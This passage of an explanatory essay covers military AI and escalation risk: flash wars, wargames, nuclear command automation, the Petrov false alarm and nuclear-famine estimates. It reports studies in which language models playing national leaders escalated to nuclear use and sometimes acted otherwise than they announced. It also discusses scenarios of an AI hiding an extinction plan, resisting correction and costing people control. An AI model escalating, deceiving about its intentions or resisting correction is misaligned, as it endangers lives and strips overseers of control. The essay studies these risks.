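Experts still disagree about the cause. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, replied that the big seller made less than 5% of the sales during the steepest three and a half minutes, and sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. CME had an interest in defending its own market, but regulators could check these figures. American authorities later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the market that day by placing orders he planned to cancel.

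*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used records of individual trades and found that high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern as prices fell. This is evidence against the idea that trading programs reacted to one another in increasingly extreme ways. It also suggests that in war, machines might turn a shock into a collapse without doing anything unusual.

### What could serve as a pause between enemies

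The five-second pause worked because one company ran the market and could stop everyone at once. Nobody could gain by trading during the pause, and traders used the time to enter, change or cancel orders. But the regulators' advisers warned that five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. New safeguards did not prevent another flash crash in August 2015.

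No company or government runs the battlefield. "Battlefields lack these fail-safes", as Foreign Policy (2018) puts it, and Scharre told 80,000 Hours that there is no good way to call a timeout in a war. A pause would also have to last much longer than five seconds for people to use it. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* claims that people who think for less than a minute overlook contradictory information and suppress their doubts. One minute is surely not a sharp boundary, but the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about that long.

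Armed forces could still arrange several partial substitutes.

| Substitute | How it would interrupt the fighting | Who has to agree | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firing limit | A machine stops after a set number of shots until a person renews its orders | One side | The enemy can attack while it waits |
| Distance | Rival machines stay too far apart to react to each other | Usually both sides | Impractical in a narrow strait |
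| Rules for encounters | Both sides publish how their machines signal and give way | Both sides | Little use once shooting starts |
| Hotline | Leaders explain that an attack was a mistake | Both sides | Takes minutes or hours, and the enemy may not believe it |

Defense One describes the difficulty of stopping as a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would be better off if both stopped, but whichever stops first is exposed to the other's attacks. How serious this is depends on what a country would lose by stopping briefly. A navy could probably accept the loss of 20 cheap drone boats while an officer worked out what was happening, but it could not switch off its missile defences during an attack. Firing limits are therefore most practical for cheap machines on peacetime patrol, where an accidental war would also be most likely to start.

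Rules for encounters would also take little effort, but the existing ones were written for craft with crews. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander, ran a wargame on this at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Breaking Defense reports that he found some agreements require precautions that a ship without a crew can't take, such as having a lookout on duty at all times, and others apply only to craft with people on board.

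Rivals have agreed on such rules before. CNAS (2021) traces much of the interest in them to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which showed how easily a confrontation could escalate. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1972 they agreed on how their warships should behave near each other.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that none of the Cold War's many smaller wars grew into a war between the superpowers partly because the superpowers communicated directly and their leaders had hours to decide. Its model multiplies the rate of small wars by the probabilities that great powers join on opposite sides, that this creates pressure to escalate, and that nobody relieves the pressure.

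The last factor matters a lot if crisis management usually works. Suppose that leaders defuse 95% of dangerous crises and that faster weapons reduce this to 90%. That small drop would double the share of crises they fail to defuse, from 5% to 10%. Kempkey and her co-authors do not estimate these figures, and they think AI could also help leaders manage crises.

When stray Ukrainian drones crashed in the Baltic states in 2026, officials had time to investigate and did not retaliate against anyone. An automatic defence system programmed to strike the source of any attack would have had to target either Ukraine or Russia within seconds.

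The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law thinks military leaders should learn from the safeguards that financial regulators introduced after 2010. A firing limit is the easiest substitute in the table to copy, because an army can adopt it without its enemy's agreement.

### Fewer dead soldiers and more wars

A government that invades another country usually has to explain its soldiers' deaths at home. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that replacing soldiers with machines will weaken this restraint. Even on the generous assumption that autonomous weapons will kill no more civilians than soldiers do, they expect more wars, because strong countries could attack weak ones with less opposition at home, and evenly matched rivals could more easily start small clashes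 that might grow. Better weapons would increase this risk, because governments would need to send even fewer soldiers.

The weaker side would have trouble deterring an attack. If it can't kill the invader's soldiers, it may turn to assassination or terrorism in the invader's own cities. Fewer people on the battlefield would also mean fewer witnesses to war crimes.

How much robot armies would increase governments' willingness to fight depends on how much those governments care about casualties, which varies greatly. Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine despite hundreds of thousands of casualties. Elected governments are usually more sensitive to them, and for years the United States used remotely piloted drones in countries where it would probably not have sent many troops. Even with a robot army, an attacker would still have to consider the expense of war, sanctions and retaliation.

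Simmons-Edler and his co-authors propose that armies keep a meaningful number of people on the battlefield alongside their machines. This might preserve the political cost of war, but only by exposing soldiers to dangers that machines could spare them. Generals would probably struggle to justify that to the soldiers' families.

### Racing and testing

Michael Horowitz argued in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that the speed of autonomous weapons and uncertainty about what they can do could both encourage an arms race. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that needs human permission to fire may look the same as one that doesn't. A country that can't tell the difference may assume its rival's drones can fire without permission, and build autonomous weapons of its own.

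Scharre describes an "arms race in speed". He quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who asked how America should respond if its competitors' machines made worse decisions but made them faster. In many fights a quick, mediocre decision is better than a good one that comes too late, so an army could feel forced to let machines decide even if it believed people had better judgement.

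The political scientist Denise Garcia writes that competition may lead countries to use military AI before testing it enough (Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*). Suppose that a year of testing would lower the chance of a dangerous flaw from 5% to 1%. Two rivals might each skip the testing to get a year ahead. If both do, neither gains a lead, and the chance that at least one of them has a system with a dangerous flaw rises from about 2% to almost 10%.

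The Arms Control Association points out that a US government commission called for the armed forces to be ready for military AI by 2025, but also warned, deep in the same 756-page report, that unchecked use of autonomous weapons could cause "unintended conflict escalation".

There is less evidence that racing has reduced testing. The Pentagon's reduced oversight and late cybersecurity tests are consistent with Garcia's warning, but nobody has shown that fear of China or Russia caused them, rather than a wish to save money or reduce paperwork.

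Militaries also test weapons extensively in war. Ukraine and Russia learn every day which drones hit their targets, and Kempkey and her co-authors expect such lessons to speed up military competition elsewhere. But nearly everyone in range of a drone at the front is an enemy, so good performance there is very little evidence of how it would behave in a tense strait where nobody has yet fired.

### Wargames with thinking machines

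No flash war has happened yet, so researchers use wargames, in which people play governments or commanders. RAND, an American research institute, ran a wargame featuring battlefield AI and autonomous systems and published the results in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces, and they sometimes changed the level to show their resolve.

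In a RAND wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. RAND also concluded that crewed forces might deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those showing that an enemy wants to de-escalate.

The most interesting result is how players used the settings. Switching a weapon to automatic is a strong threat because it is hard to reverse, like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken. A government might therefore deliberately take people out of the decision at the most dangerous point in a crisis, and better engineering would not prevent this.

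However, this was one exploratory game. It shows that informed people could escalate a conflict by accident, but not how often this would happen or whether they would have done better without the machines. RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), a commentary by one of the people who worked on the wargame, also argues that exaggerated forecasts have had too much influence on the debate about military AI.

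RAND published a pair of smaller games in the same year. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial tabletop game so that companies of American and Russian troops could fight with robotic vehicles. In play, remotely operated vehicles were easier for an enemy to exploit than fully autonomous ones, which gives armies a reason besides speed to remove the operator. Players also used the remotely operated vehicles as bait, which they might have been less willing to do with crewed vehicles.

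CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* concludes that human decisions will remain central to managing crises, and that not knowing an enemy's algorithms increases the risk of escalation only once fighting has started. If this is right, AI is more likely to widen a war than to start one, and the most valuable safeguards are those that still work during a war.

### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024, researchers have also let language models make the decisions themselves. Rivera and colleagues published the best-known early test, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, that January. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each ran a fictional country for 14 turns. Their options ranged from negotiating to launching a full nuclear attack. The researchers tried five models in three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or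 no conflict.

All five models escalated at times, often in hard-to-predict ways, and tended to build up arms against each other. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the extra training that makes a model follow instructions and behave acceptably. Its explanation for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it". Simmons-Edler and his co-authors treat the study as evidence against relying on such models for military advice. However, the study had no human players, so it could not show that models escalate more than people do.

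*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how 107 national security experts and a set of language models played a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. The models played in separate simulations. The two groups responded similarly overall, but they differed significantly in particular actions and in how much violence they treated as allowed under their instructions.

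The models were also poor at imitating a group of people. When the researchers had them simulate a discussion before deciding, the imaginary advisers kept up what the paper calls a "farcical harmony". Real advisers argue, and their arguments sometimes prevent a bad decision. Describing the imaginary advisers as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

Both studies used models that are now very old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intentions and then acted, not always as it had announced. The models played 21 games, totalling 329 turns.

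At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands, however badly it was losing, though models sometimes reduced the violence for a while. Payne also built in accidents that made some actions more severe than the model had chosen. The opponent saw only the result and had to guess whether it was deliberate.

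The effect of deadlines is the finding most relevant to flash war. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end, but became much more aggressive when it knew time was running out. A test without a deadline could therefore have given a misleading impression of how the model would behave under time pressure.

These results are disturbing, but the 95% figure is not an estimate of what would happen in a real crisis. Payne's scenarios put nuclear powers into severe confrontations and gave them many ways to escalate. His study covered only 21 games and, like Rivera's, had no human players for comparison. If a model treats the exercise as a strategy game, imaginary deaths may also have little effect on its choices.

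A chatbot advising a tired official with ten minutes to decide is a more realistic danger than one commanding a country's forces, which no government has announced it will allow. Automation bias could make the official too ready to agree with the chatbot, but none of the three studies tested this situation.

### Why machines might calm a crisis

People start wars by mistake too. In July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computer correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but some of the crew, under stress, reported that it was descending towards them as if to attack. A machine that acted on its own data might not have fired. Arkin's point that robots feel no fear and need not shoot first therefore applies to crises as well as to battles.

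Losing a drone also angers people less than losing a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing a predicted 150 people would not have been proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In the wargames reported in political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022), players responded less violently to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft.

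The same incident also supports the opposite case. An Iranian commander said his forces could have shot down a crewed American aircraft nearby but had chosen not to. Iran seems to have attacked the drone partly because nobody was on board. If drones make clashes more frequent but each clash less dangerous, the overall risk of war depends on which change is larger. For example, three times as many clashes, each half as likely to become a war, would produce one and a half times as many wars.

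AI could also calm a crisis by giving leaders better information. If it can quickly identify a suspicious aircraft or show that an enemy's troops are only exercising, leaders have less reason to assume the worst. Scharre, who warns about flash wars, accepts that automation could give decision-makers more time by speeding up the work that comes before a decision. Automation may therefore reduce the danger if people get more time to decide, but it increases the danger if the machine acts before they can.

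Leaders also know about these risks. Harvard's Belfer Center expects senior American officials to restrict fully autonomous weapons if China blockades Taiwan, because the weapons could escalate the crisis. Scharre thinks soldiers are better than machines at following vague but important instructions, such as that they may defend themselves but must not start a war. Officials who agree with him will probably keep people in charge at first, but they might not continue to once a war had begun and the enemy's machines were winning.

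### How small a rise in risk would outweigh the soldiers saved

Aguirre offers a way to weigh the soldiers' lives that machines would save against the risk of a much larger war. Suppose a war fought by people kills N soldiers and has a probability Pn of growing into a nuclear war that kills M people. The expected number of deaths is N + PnM. If machines replace the soldiers, N falls to zero but the probability changes to Py, so the expected number of deaths is PyM.

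Machines therefore lead to more deaths when PyM is greater than N + PnM, which means when Py − Pn is greater than N/M. Aguirre mistakenly gives the difference in deaths as (Py − Pn)(M − N), which would make machines the worse choice after any increase in the probability, however small. The correct difference is (Py − Pn)M − N, so machines would still be the better choice if the increase were small enough.

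If a nuclear war would kill a billion people and machines would save 50,000 soldiers, the machines would save lives on balance only if they raised the chance of nuclear war by less than 0.005 percentage points (50,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000). If they saved a million soldiers who would otherwise die, the limit would be 0.1 percentage points.

The same method works for a period of years instead of a single war. If wars kill 87,000 people a year and automation prevents a quarter of these deaths for 30 years, it would save about 650,000 lives. A rise of 0.065 percentage points in the chance of nuclear war over those 30 years would cancel the benefit.

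More frequent wars could have the same effect even if each war were no more dangerous. If every war has a 0.1% chance of turning nuclear, and robot armies lead governments to fight two wars instead of one, the extra war adds a million expected deaths. Machines would have to save more than a million soldiers in the original war to offset those expected deaths.

None of this shows that machines would raise the probability of nuclear war. If they made crises calmer, Py would be lower than Pn, and the case for using them would be much stronger than one based only on saving soldiers' lives. The calculation also assumes that machines would save every soldier and leave civilian deaths unchanged.

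Experiments can't show whether replacing soldiers with machines changes the chance of nuclear war, because the differences that matter are so small. To reliably distinguish a 1% chance that a war turns nuclear from a 1.1% chance, researchers would need to observe about 160,000 wars fought with soldiers and as many fought with machines. They can run that many simulations with language models, but the results apply to real wars only if the models behave as real governments and weapons would.

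## What happens when machines replace judgement in nuclear command

The chance that a war turns nuclear depends partly on how governments detect an attack and order a response. They rely on satellites, radars, command centres, communication links and the people who run them, together called nuclear command, control and communications, or nuclear command. The system has to launch weapons whenever the leader orders it and must never launch them otherwise. These aims conflict, because a check that prevents a mistaken launch could also delay or block a real order.

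### From sensor to launch

A missile launched from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast could arrive in half that time or less. Officers would first have to detect the missiles, check the warning and brief the president, who might then have less than ten minutes to decide. The time pressure comes mainly from an option called launch on warning, in which a country fires its land-based missiles before the enemy's can destroy them. A country that relies on hidden submarines can wait until the first warheads explode before it decides.

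| Stage | What happens | What machines already do | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | Satellites detect the heat of a rocket, and radars pick up the missile later | Detect and track possible launches | Check that the sensors are working |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether an attack is under way | Calculate where the missiles came from and where they will land | Decide how far to trust the warning |
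| Decision | The leader chooses whether to retaliate | Help planners to prepare options in advance | Choose an option or wait |
| Transmission | The order reaches the crews | Encrypt and carry the message | Verify the order and launch |

Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that American early warning is semi-automated and that human operators still interpret the results. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that judges whether an object is probably a missile from how fast and how high it is flying and what shape it has. More recently, the Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. This would extend the use of AI from warning to assessment, which people now mostly do themselves.

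The Soviet Union went furthest in automating the decision to launch. Its Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, entered service in the 1980s to guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Officers would switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected signs of a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, it could launch the arsenal semi-automatically, though Maas and colleagues note that a few human operators remained involved. In most accounts, they sat in a deep bunker and could send up rockets that broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

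Perimeter may have made one kind of accident less likely. A leader who trusted it could wait out a doubtful warning, because retaliation would still follow if the warning proved true. It also relied on signs of nuclear explosions, which are harder to mistake than signs of missiles in flight. But a nuclear accident during a crisis might have met its conditions if communications had failed at the same time. Because the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, the system did little to deter the United States.

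### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. Relations with the United States were very bad. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner and killed all 269 people on board.

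A siren sounded, and the computer reported that the United States had launched a missile. It rated the warning highly reliable and soon reported four more launches. Petrov could not launch missiles himself. His job was to judge the warning and report to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to advise the Soviet leader.

Petrov later said in interviews that he had learned an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, because its purpose would be to destroy Soviet weapons before anyone could use them. Starting a nuclear war with five missiles therefore made no sense to him.

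Petrov also distrusted the equipment. He was an engineer who knew the system well, and he thought the military had rushed it into service. The warning had passed about 30 automatic checks so quickly that he suspected a fault. Specialists watching the satellite images could not see a rocket's flame, though the light made it hard to be sure.

Ground radars showed nothing either, but the missiles would still have been below their horizon, so Petrov had to decide before radar could confirm or rule out an attack. He reported a false alarm, and several minutes later the radars confirmed that no missiles were coming. He said afterwards that he had thought the odds were about even that the alarm was real. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had registered on the satellites' sensors as rocket flames.

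### What a trained system would have concluded

The computer in the bunker had already raised a false alarm. An image recognition program trained on recorded launches might have made the same mistake if its training examples included no sunlight reflected at that angle. With enough such examples, it would probably have rejected the alarm, but engineers may not think to add them until after the first mistake.

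A system could also have factored in how rare attacks are. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, and the satellites raised a false alarm once in 1,000 nights. In 100,000 nights there would be about one real attack and 100 false alarms, so an alarm would have about a 1% chance of being real. If only 1 in 50 real attacks would start with so few missiles, but 9 in 10 false alarms would show so few, that chance would fall to about 1 in 4,500. If a crisis made an attack 100 times as likely, it would rise to about 2%.

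None of these figures could have come from past data, because there had never been a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. A program that labelled every alarm false would have been right every time, but it would have been useless for detecting a real attack. To estimate how an American attack would begin, someone had to think about what the Americans would want to achieve.

A language model could now easily explain, as Petrov did, why five missiles would be a strange way to start a war, because its training data includes a great deal about nuclear strategy. The data also includes accounts of Petrov's case, so the model's answer to a question about that case is poor evidence of how it would handle a new one. An enemy might also exploit a rule that treats small attacks as false alarms, by using a few missiles to kill the leadership first.

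Petrov's case doesn't prove that human judgement is reliable. It is famous because he was right, and if an officer's mistake had started a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to write about it. Human judgement can also bring a nuclear war closer. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, according to some of those on board, the captain of a Soviet submarine wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American warships until a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

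Petrov's main argument would not have worked in November 1979 either, when a training program got into live American warning computers and screens showed a huge Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, and these showed no missiles. The two cases support having several independent checks, including a person who can ask whether an attack makes sense, more than they support relying on one wise officer.

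It is also unclear whether Petrov prevented a war. If he had reported the attack as real, his superiors might have doubted it for the same reasons, or waited for radar to confirm it.

### Six routes to a nuclear war

Maas and colleagues describe six ways in which AI could make nuclear war more likely. Some would tempt a government to attack deliberately. Others could start a war that neither side wanted, through false information, an accident or the actions of a third country.

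The most obvious way to replace human judgement in nuclear command is to let AI authorise a launch or choose targets without human review, so that a false alarm could lead directly to a nuclear strike. Some American commentators have called for an AI version of Perimeter, but senior defence officials have rejected the idea, and Maas and colleagues saw no sign that China was focusing on automated launch. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon still has other priorities. Automated launch therefore looks unlikely for now. AI that draws up nuclear target lists is more plausible, because the American military used AI to identify targets in its 2026 war against Iran.

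AI could also leave people in charge but give them less time. If it speeds up fighting between conventional forces, leaders may feel they have to decide about nuclear weapons before they understand what is happening. They may also rush if they wrongly believe that a rival's AI could disarm their country within minutes. Time pressure seems one of the likelier dangers, especially since one language model in the wargames became more aggressive when it faced a deadline. But the shortest deadlines come from missile flight times, which AI doesn't change.

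Nuclear forces also depend on many systems outside nuclear command, such as power grids, intelligence databases and the vehicles that carry warheads. An AI failure in one of these could disrupt nuclear forces whose managers thought they had kept AI out. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, reports that AI is already supporting intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations across the nuclear enterprise. Most failures in these systems would probably cause only confusion, unless they happened during a crisis.

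Another danger is that a country or terrorist group could use a convincing fake video or message to provoke a war between two of its enemies. In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister responded to an invented story about an Israeli nuclear threat by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The story didn't require AI, and no conflict followed. Fakes are now much cheaper to make and more convincing. Even so, a fake video is more likely to worsen a crisis, or to make leaders doubt a genuine message from the other side, than to cause a launch by itself, because it doesn't make radar show incoming missiles.

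The danger from AI-assisted hacking has probably grown most since 2023, when Maas and colleagues knew of no state systematically using AI in cyberattacks. Hackers would find it very hard to launch a missile, because governments isolate launch systems from public networks and crews must act on the order. It might be easier to blind a warning system or feed it false data. An attack could also start a war by mistake if its target served both nuclear and conventional forces. A hacker trying to disrupt communications in a conventional war might appear to be preparing a nuclear strike, and the victim could not quickly find out who was responsible or why.

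Finally, AI could weaken a country's confidence that its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. For example, cheap underwater drones might track its submarines, which could tempt an enemy to strike first or the country to use its weapons before losing them. An enemy striking first would have to find nearly all the submarines. If a country has eight at sea and an enemy has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently, the chance of finding all eight is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. At 50% each, it is only 0.4%. But a breakthrough that made submarines easy to detect would expose them all together, so the real chance could be higher than this calculation gives.

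In June 2025, Ukraine's "Spiderweb" drone operation hit Russian aircraft, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. This partly tested whether a drone attack on nuclear forces would provoke a nuclear response. Russia didn't respond with a nuclear attack, probably in part because its missiles and submarines were unharmed. People flew those drones, but autonomous ones could have done the same damage. Drones that only watch nuclear forces could also cause alarm, since the country being watched may think an attack is coming.

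All the routes that depend on false information are more dangerous for a country that might launch on warning. A false alarm shouldn't make a government fire if it has firmly decided to wait for explosions.

### What governments have promised

The United States and China made their first joint statement on the subject on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that the two leaders affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement isn't a treaty, and it doesn't mention early warning or the advice that leaders receive. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that neither country had been about to hand the decision to AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The two governments therefore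 gave up an option that neither seemed to want, but the statement was still useful as a first step.

The following month, Congress put a related policy into American law. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, provides that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards and lists three: the functioning of the weapons, the checking of orders from commanders, and the need for "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision. The law does not require a person to assess a warning before the president hears of it. The same section describes AI as a way to make early-warning networks more secure.

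The Biden administration's own policy was broader, keeping a human "in the loop" for informing nuclear decisions as well as executing them (Liang, 2024, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*). France and Britain have promised human control of and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions. How much that promise covers depends on which actions count as critical. A program that filters out false missile tracks surely informs the decision, but an official could argue that it isn't critical because other sensors exist.

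The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23), adopted on 1 December 2025, calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems as a whole until all nuclear weapons have been eliminated. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which these systems will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons by themselves.

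The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, six of the nine nuclear-armed states. No nuclear-weapon state voted in favour (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*). The vote shows that these governments don't want the General Assembly, whose resolutions are not binding, to set the rules for their nuclear systems. It doesn't show that they want automated launch, since several had already promised not to automate it.

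### A human decision based on a machine's report

A government could keep every promise to leave the launch decision to humans and still start a war because of a machine's mistake. If a president orders retaliation because AI has falsely detected 300 incoming missiles, a human has still made the decision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that human control means much if leaders rely on AI assessments, or have so little time that they must.

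Automation bias makes this worse, but a president without that bias could still be misled. Petrov could ask colleagues what they saw in the satellite pictures, while someone who receives only a summary and a confidence score has much less to question.

Warning systems guard against error by comparing different kinds of sensor. Suppose satellites and radars each produce one false alarm a year, lasting ten minutes, and their faults are independent. Two false alarms would overlap about once in 26,000 years (525,600 minutes in a year ÷ a 20-minute window for overlap). Now suppose AI combines their data, and one in 100 of each sensor's false alarms comes from a fault in the AI that makes both sensors appear to agree. Officers would then see a false attack, apparently confirmed by both sensors, about once a century, or roughly 260 times as often, even though neither sensor had become less accurate.

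It is unclear whether AI would increase or reduce false alarms overall. Garcia expects more false alarms if governments use AI in early warning. Agahi thinks AI could help prevent them by comparing a suspected launch with the heat patterns of earlier ones, or by spotting a faulty sensor. But Agahi also warns that AI may fail to account for the political and military situation. Garcia and Agahi could both be right, because AI might remove many ordinary false alarms and add a few very convincing ones, which matter more.

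Agahi cites the February 2026 strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, to show the danger of trusting AI-generated assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. A president has minutes to assess a missile warning, while planners of a conventional strike can often take hours to check a target.

The obvious protection is to keep at least one sensor's data separate from the AI and show it directly to trained officers. Governments could also use AI only to cast doubt on alarms, not to confirm them. An error would then be more likely to hide a real attack than to create a false alarm, and missing an attack is a much smaller risk for a country whose submarines could still retaliate.

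The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to hold regular independent reviews of how its systems, including AI, could fail. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the principle of human launch authority into working safeguards. But governments are unlikely to show their warning systems to an enemy, so promises to separate data or slow down decisions would depend largely on trust.

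### Deaths from blast and famine

A nuclear war could easily kill more than a million people. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed at least 214,000 people, and many modern warheads are far more powerful. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that the American war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at the time, recalled a projection of up to 600 million deaths worldwide, including those from fallout on neighbouring countries.

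These figures left out the effect on the climate. Burning cities could send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues studied the resulting famine in a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*. They used a climate model to estimate how much the soot would cool the Earth, and other models to estimate how much food would then come from crops and fisheries. They then calculated how many people each country could feed, assuming that countries stopped trading food.

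| War | Soot | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 larger weapons | 37 million tonnes | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| United States, Russia and their allies, 4,400 weapons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, famine would kill almost 15 times as many people as the weapons would, mostly in countries that nobody had attacked.

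The amount of soot is the most uncertain part of the estimate. A team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a war with 100 small weapons in 2018 and found that much less soot would rise high enough to stay aloft. Robock and his colleagues disagree, mainly about how much material would burn and how fiercely. The famine figures also assume that people adapt very little. In 2025, Yuning Shi and colleagues estimated that the largest war would cut the world's maize harvest by about 80%, but farmers could recover some of the loss by planting faster-ripening varieties. Even if the true death toll were a tenth of the estimate, it would be more than 500 million.

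This makes nuclear war by far the clearest way for a machine's error to cause a global catastrophe. One leader who believed a false warning could use weapons that already exist, whereas a drone fleet would have to kill a million people one at a time.

### Why some people would probably survive

Xia and her colleagues modelled a world of about 6.7 billion people, of whom about a billion would still have food after the largest war. Australia and New Zealand would do much better than most countries, because they are far from the likely targets and normally grow much more food than they eat. The soot would fall out of the atmosphere over roughly a decade, so the cold would not last indefinitely.

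Maas and colleagues cite analyses in which humanity survives a collapse that kills more than 99.99% of people. Others reply that the survivors might gradually die out or build a much worse society. The review *Extinction of the human species* concludes that extinction may seem unlikely but cannot be ruled out. Permanent collapse is harder to dismiss than extinction, because nobody has seen an industrial society try to rebuild after losing most of its people.

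RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined whether AI could wipe out humanity using nuclear weapons, diseases or climate change, not how likely it was to try. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

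The team thought nuclear weapons would probably not cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and scattered for the explosions to kill everyone. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland, and burning the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

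Humans might die out in a smaller disaster than the asteroid impact, which weakens the comparison. But people can fish, store food and heat their homes, which dinosaurs could not. An accidental war would also be less deadly than the attack RAND imagined, because the two sides would aim at each other and not at every human settlement. If an AI trying to kill everyone with nuclear weapons would probably fail, a mistaken launch is even less likely to cause human extinction.

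RAND did find other ways extinction was possible. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But a combination of engineered diseases could come close to killing everyone if the AI could also reach communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred million tonnes of certain very powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet too hot to live on.

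Vermeer believes none of this could happen by accident. The AI would need to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its plan, and keep operating after society collapsed. He accepts that someone might create such an AI, perhaps without meaning to, but opposes halting AI development because people value its benefits.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that the method of killing hardly matters once people have lost control, because the AI could then take as long as it liked. This is a good objection to judging each weapon separately, but it doesn't show that nuclear war is more likely to kill everyone. An AI that had taken control would also have a strong reason to avoid nuclear war, which could destroy the power stations and factories it depended on.

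## How handing decisions to AI could cost humanity control of its future

People could lose control of their future without a nuclear war or a swarm of drones if AI agents resisted correction, governments stopped serving people they no longer needed, or a small group used machines to seize power and keep it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk, because humanity couldn't learn from the mistake and try again.

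People can lose control without anyone else gaining it. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, AI could make people lose control just by disrupting something they depend on, such as the food supply. People can also lose control at one level and keep it at another. A town that can't overrule the software running its traffic lights has lost control of the lights, but it can still vote to replace them. A loss becomes permanent only when people can no longer reverse it at any level.

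### Agents that resist correction

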